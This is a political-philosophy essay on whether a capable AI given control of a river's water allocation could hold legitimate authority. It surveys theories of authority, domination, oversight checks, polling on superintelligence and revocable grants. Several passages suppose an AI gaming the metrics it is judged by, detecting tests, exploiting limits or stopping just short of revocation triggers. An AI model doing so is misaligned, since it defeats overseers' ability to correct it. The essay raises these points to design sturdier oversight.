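An organization whose reviewers approve everything could drop the review and let the AI decide. Suppose a state in a long drought passes a law that lets an AI set, hour by hour, how much of a river's water goes to each farm, town and wetland. The AI makes thousands of decisions a day, and no human can follow how it weighs them. Some farmers lose their crops. The legislature has clearly given the AI control of the water, but that may not oblige those farmers to accept its decisions.

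### Reasons to obey

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) defines authority as the power to impose duties on other people at will. If a farmer is under an AI's authority and it tells her to leave her gate closed, she has a duty to do so even if the AI is mistaken. Advice would not create that duty, and neither would the threat of a fine, which would only give her a reason to avoid the fine.

The service conception of authority, which Raz revises and defends in *The Problem of Authority*, is the theory most favorable to the AI. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by using their own judgment. Everyone on the river already has reasons to keep the taps running and to spare the wetlands. By this standard, if they would act better on those reasons by following the AI's orders, they should obey it, even if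 they don't understand its calculations.

They do need some way to tell that it is serving them. Raz's theory requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani thinks this condition causes problems for the theory. A similar condition is central for Viehoff. If people find it as hard to identify a reliable expert as to judge the matter themselves, they gain nothing by obeying one. He thinks this is usually true in politics, because citizens with different outlooks have reason to trust different experts, or none, so no expert has authority over all of them.

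People might agree more easily about an AI with a public record of managing a water supply than about a human economist, since anyone can see whether the taps ran dry. But to judge that record, they also need to know how much water they would have had under human managers, because a wet winter improves any manager's record.

Even a flawless record may not be enough to justify giving an AI authority. David Estlund calls the inference from "I know best" to "I should rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound (2006). If knowing best were enough, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether they were correct. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. The economist Bryan Caplan answered, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General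 Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and he wondered whether Estlund's test assumes that democracy is right. In the river example, most people might accept that the AI predicts flows better than they do, but far fewer would accept that it knows better whether an orchard matters more than a salmon run.

The state may be able to avoid this dispute. Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey experts from a decision to give experts an office. People owe a judge obedience because the law gives her office that power, and they would owe the same obedience to a less able lawyer in that office. The legislature could likewise rank towns, farms and wetlands itself and give the AI an office with power only to apply the ranking. People would then have to obey the AI's orders because of the law, which the legislature could repeal. Viehoff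 doesn't think experts have a right to such offices, but he allows voters to prefer experts when filling them.

### Reasons people can follow

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if people can follow the reasons for it and reasonable citizens could accept them. A farmer can follow a law that puts drinking water ahead of crops. But if an AI allocates the water and she asks why her field went dry and her neighbor's didn't, the true answer may be a calculation that no human can follow.

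*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. An AI's reasoning is opaque if people only lack the tools to read it, which is an engineering problem. It is incomprehensible if someone with full access to it still couldn't follow it, and Rost thinks no tool could then meet Rawls's standard.

The AI could write the farmer a justification she does understand, but a justification can be sound and still have nothing to do with how the AI chose her field. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which is about the state as much as about machines, argues that an understandable justification isn't enough, because it also matters how the powerful reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it.

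### The kind master

Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if he could interfere in your life as he pleases, whether or not he ever does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that the slave will probably adjust his behavior to what the master wants, which lets the master control him without interfering. A town that depends on an AI for water might likewise drop plans for new housing because it expects that the AI wouldn't supply them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Pettit's contrast between people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them and people who are more or less invulnerable to it. Citizens under a benevolent AI they can't check are in the first position.

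Philosophers who think that only actual interference makes people less free would see no loss of freedom here as long as the AI behaves well. Power over others also isn't always domination. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. But players can usually tell whether a coach is any good and quit if he isn't, while people who live along the river can't easily judge the AI or opt out of its control.

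Fiduciary theory requires less of the people who are ruled. It treats a ruler as a trustee, who holds power for others. According to Rost, people don't have to choose the trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest and the arrangement must be revocable. People must also be able to assess how well the trustee performs, which is difficult when the trustee is a highly capable AI. A child can't assess her guardian, so the law lets a judge do it for her, but nobody can fill the judge's role if no human can assess the AI.

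### Central banks, courts and a Roman dictator

Voters already obey institutions whose reasoning they don't follow. Few could explain how a central bank picks an interest rate, and few read court judgments. Rost argues that these arrangements work because somebody outside the institution can follow its reasoning. Legislators with economists on their staff can see whether a bank is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. A diligent enough reader can follow a 200-page judicial opinion.

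These checks also make up for each other's failures. A bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can appoint someone else. If three checks each miss 30 percent of bad policies and fail independently, 2.7 percent of bad policies escape all three, but 30 percent escape if the checks all miss the same policies because nobody understands them. Rost expects the checks on an AI far more able than its overseers to fail together in this way, since publishing its reasons, questioning it and punishing it all depend on someone being able to judge its work.

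Results are also harder to judge when an AI produces them. It may change a region so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people will measure its work and improve the measured results at the expense of things nobody measures, whereas a central bank can't do much to hide inflation from shoppers.

In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to give up power and could punish him if he refused. An AI might not care about its reputation, and people might have no way to punish it.

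Rost concludes from cases like these that theories of government assume rulers and ruled of roughly similar ability, which nobody had to state because it had always been true. To drop that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI that has a limited job and at least tries to do it. Humans can in principle override this AI and must periodically reauthorize it. Rost thinks better institutions might stop the job from expanding and avoid dependence on a single system, while holding the AI to account and correcting it depend more on technical progress. But Rost sees no existing theory of what a legitimate reason would be when citizens can't follow it, or of what it would mean to contest a ruler much more able than everyone who objects.

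One objection is that a test built from democratic theory was bound to reject such an AI. Rost replies that the same test gives varied results for existing institutions, but that answers only part of the objection. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail across a radical gap almost by definition. The argument doesn't show how capable an AI must be before the checks fail. Overseers might always be able to evaluate an AI that is superhuman at a narrow job with visible results, such as predicting floods, well enough for the checks to work.

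### Ratings of six existing arrangements

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines existing arrangements for early signs of the problem. The table lists them from the smallest gap between AI and overseer to the largest, except for the nuclear inspectors, who are included only because people often propose them as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Power to correct | Resilience | Decisions at the right level |
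|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
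| Britain's AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

These ratings are the judgments of one analyst, Rost, who also devised the test and presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to check. They also can't separate the effect of the AI's ability from that of the institution's quality. Voluntary commitments rate worst, but they are recent and companies wrote them for themselves, so they might rate poorly even if the AI were simple. The most studied sentencing tool in the United States is barely better than untrained volunteers at predicting who will reoffend, yet it has as many strained ratings as the EU AI Act. Its methods are a trade secret, but a law could require their disclosure.

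The nuclear comparison is more instructive. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as clever as the people who built them. AI is harder to inspect because tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested.

Rost also observes that a legitimate decision must come with reasons people can assess, but a regulator can have a system switched off without understanding it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its "strong" rating for correction largely because it can recall medical devices.

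### Consent to building such systems

The law that put the AI in charge of the river presupposed that such an AI existed. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) raises the prior question of why AI companies should consider themselves democratically authorized to build such powerful systems.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its full text. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the development will be done safely and controllably. The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and more than 133,000 people have now signed. Anthony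 Aguirre, the institute's director, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether doing so was all right.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development as it was then taking place. An organization that wants a ban paid for this poll, but other polls had similar results. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 58 percent opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Fortune's *64% of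 Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten consider it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control.

Poll results on restricting AI depend on how the question is worded. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, while the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

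People may also know too little to give informed answers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people can't commit to something they don't understand. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48 percent right on average, no better than guessing. But refusing requires less understanding than consenting, as when a patient turns down an operation, so if the public knows too little to refuse superintelligence, it also knows too little to agree to it. A poll still isn't a decision, because respondents haven't heard the other side and don't have to live with the result of their answers.

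### Two replies

A reader commenting on thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to the printing press, ever met the Statement's criteria. Probably none had everyone's consent, and requiring it would let any one person block anything. But the Statement's criterion of "strong public buy-in" is a much weaker requirement than unanimity. People could also change their minds about earlier technologies, as they did when they required seat belts after decades of driving. If superintelligence might take away the ability to change course, agreement beforehand matters more than it did for cars.

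The other reply is that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease may die waiting for a treatment that a more capable AI would have found. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics, so delay prolongs our exposure to them. But he concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the risk from those other threats.

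For example, suppose the other threats amount to a 1 percent risk over ten years. If a ten-year delay would reduce the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent, the delay is worthwhile. If the risk from AI is only 1 percent, even a delay that removed all of it would only break even. Nobody knows the real numbers, and this calculation counts only survival, not what a delay would mean for the patient.

Neither building nor waiting has everyone's consent, so the lack of consent can't by itself settle which to choose. It does support using a procedure that gives the people affected a say, which they don't have when a handful of companies decide alone. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide, international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientists ranked ahead of the companies, according to its full analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). An American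 vote could not represent the rest of the world, though, and President Trump has opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage.

Enforcing a ban could create a power that nobody can check. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, argued that stopping superintelligence until someone proves it safe would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". That defends the Statement against the charge that it is vague, but someone who accepts Pettit's account of freedom should still ask who would oversee the enforcer.

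### Terms that make a grant easier to defend

Rost suggests confining an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. The state could let the AI move water but not rank the users. But a limited job tends to grow. A legislature pleased with the AI's work may hand it the dams and then the power grid. In a flood, the AI may act beyond the law, and legislators may approve this afterward because it worked. The boundary may also be unclear, since water affects both electricity and food. Rost proposes a different remedy for each case: limits that are hard to amend, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that settles where the boundary lies.

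A time limit helps most if authority lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. Inaction then ends the arrangement instead of extending it.

To be able to reverse the grant, the state needs people who can still run the river and gates they can work by hand. It also has to control upgrades, because a grant made to one AI shouldn't pass unnoticed to a very different one. The FDA lets manufacturers list in advance the changes they may make to an AI device, and any other change requires a new review. Rost thinks developers of the most capable AI could follow the same principle, but warns that a system able to detect the limits might exploit them.

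Someone other than the AI or its developer should choose what to measure and collect the data. The state could have the AI manage randomly chosen districts and leave human managers in the others. People could then compare the AI's results with the human managers' results, which they couldn't do from the AI's record alone, and they wouldn't need to understand any of its decisions. The comparison wouldn't reveal damage that takes 20 years to appear or that spreads into the districts under human management.

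### A right to revoke that people can use

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to withdraw consent, and that the public must therefore be able to raise problems together after an AI is in use. Collecting reports can reveal patterns that no individual sees. One farmer whose well drops by a few inches may blame the weather, but 300 such reports from the same valley would be a reason to investigate.

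But people may not notice the harm. Suppose the AI begins to serve people badly, and each annual review has a 20 percent chance of detecting it. People will then live under a bad authority for about five years on average before they use their right to revoke it. An expiry date changes little if the same reviewers decide whether to renew the AI's authority using the same evidence.

The law could reduce how much people have to notice by naming results that end the AI's authority automatically, such as three towns without water on the same day. Nobody would have to work out the cause or win an argument with an AI that can explain everything. The AI should also have no part in the debate about renewing its authority, because such systems are so persuasive. However, automatic triggers catch only the failures that legislators thought of, and a capable AI could stop just short of setting them off.

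The state could also take back control of the river for one month every year, even if no one has complained. Human managers would waste some water that month, and a few crops might fail, but the managers would keep their skills and everyone could compare the results with the rest of the year. If the towns run dry, the legislature will learn that it can no longer use its right to revoke the AI's authority in practice, and it can start training more managers before it needs them.
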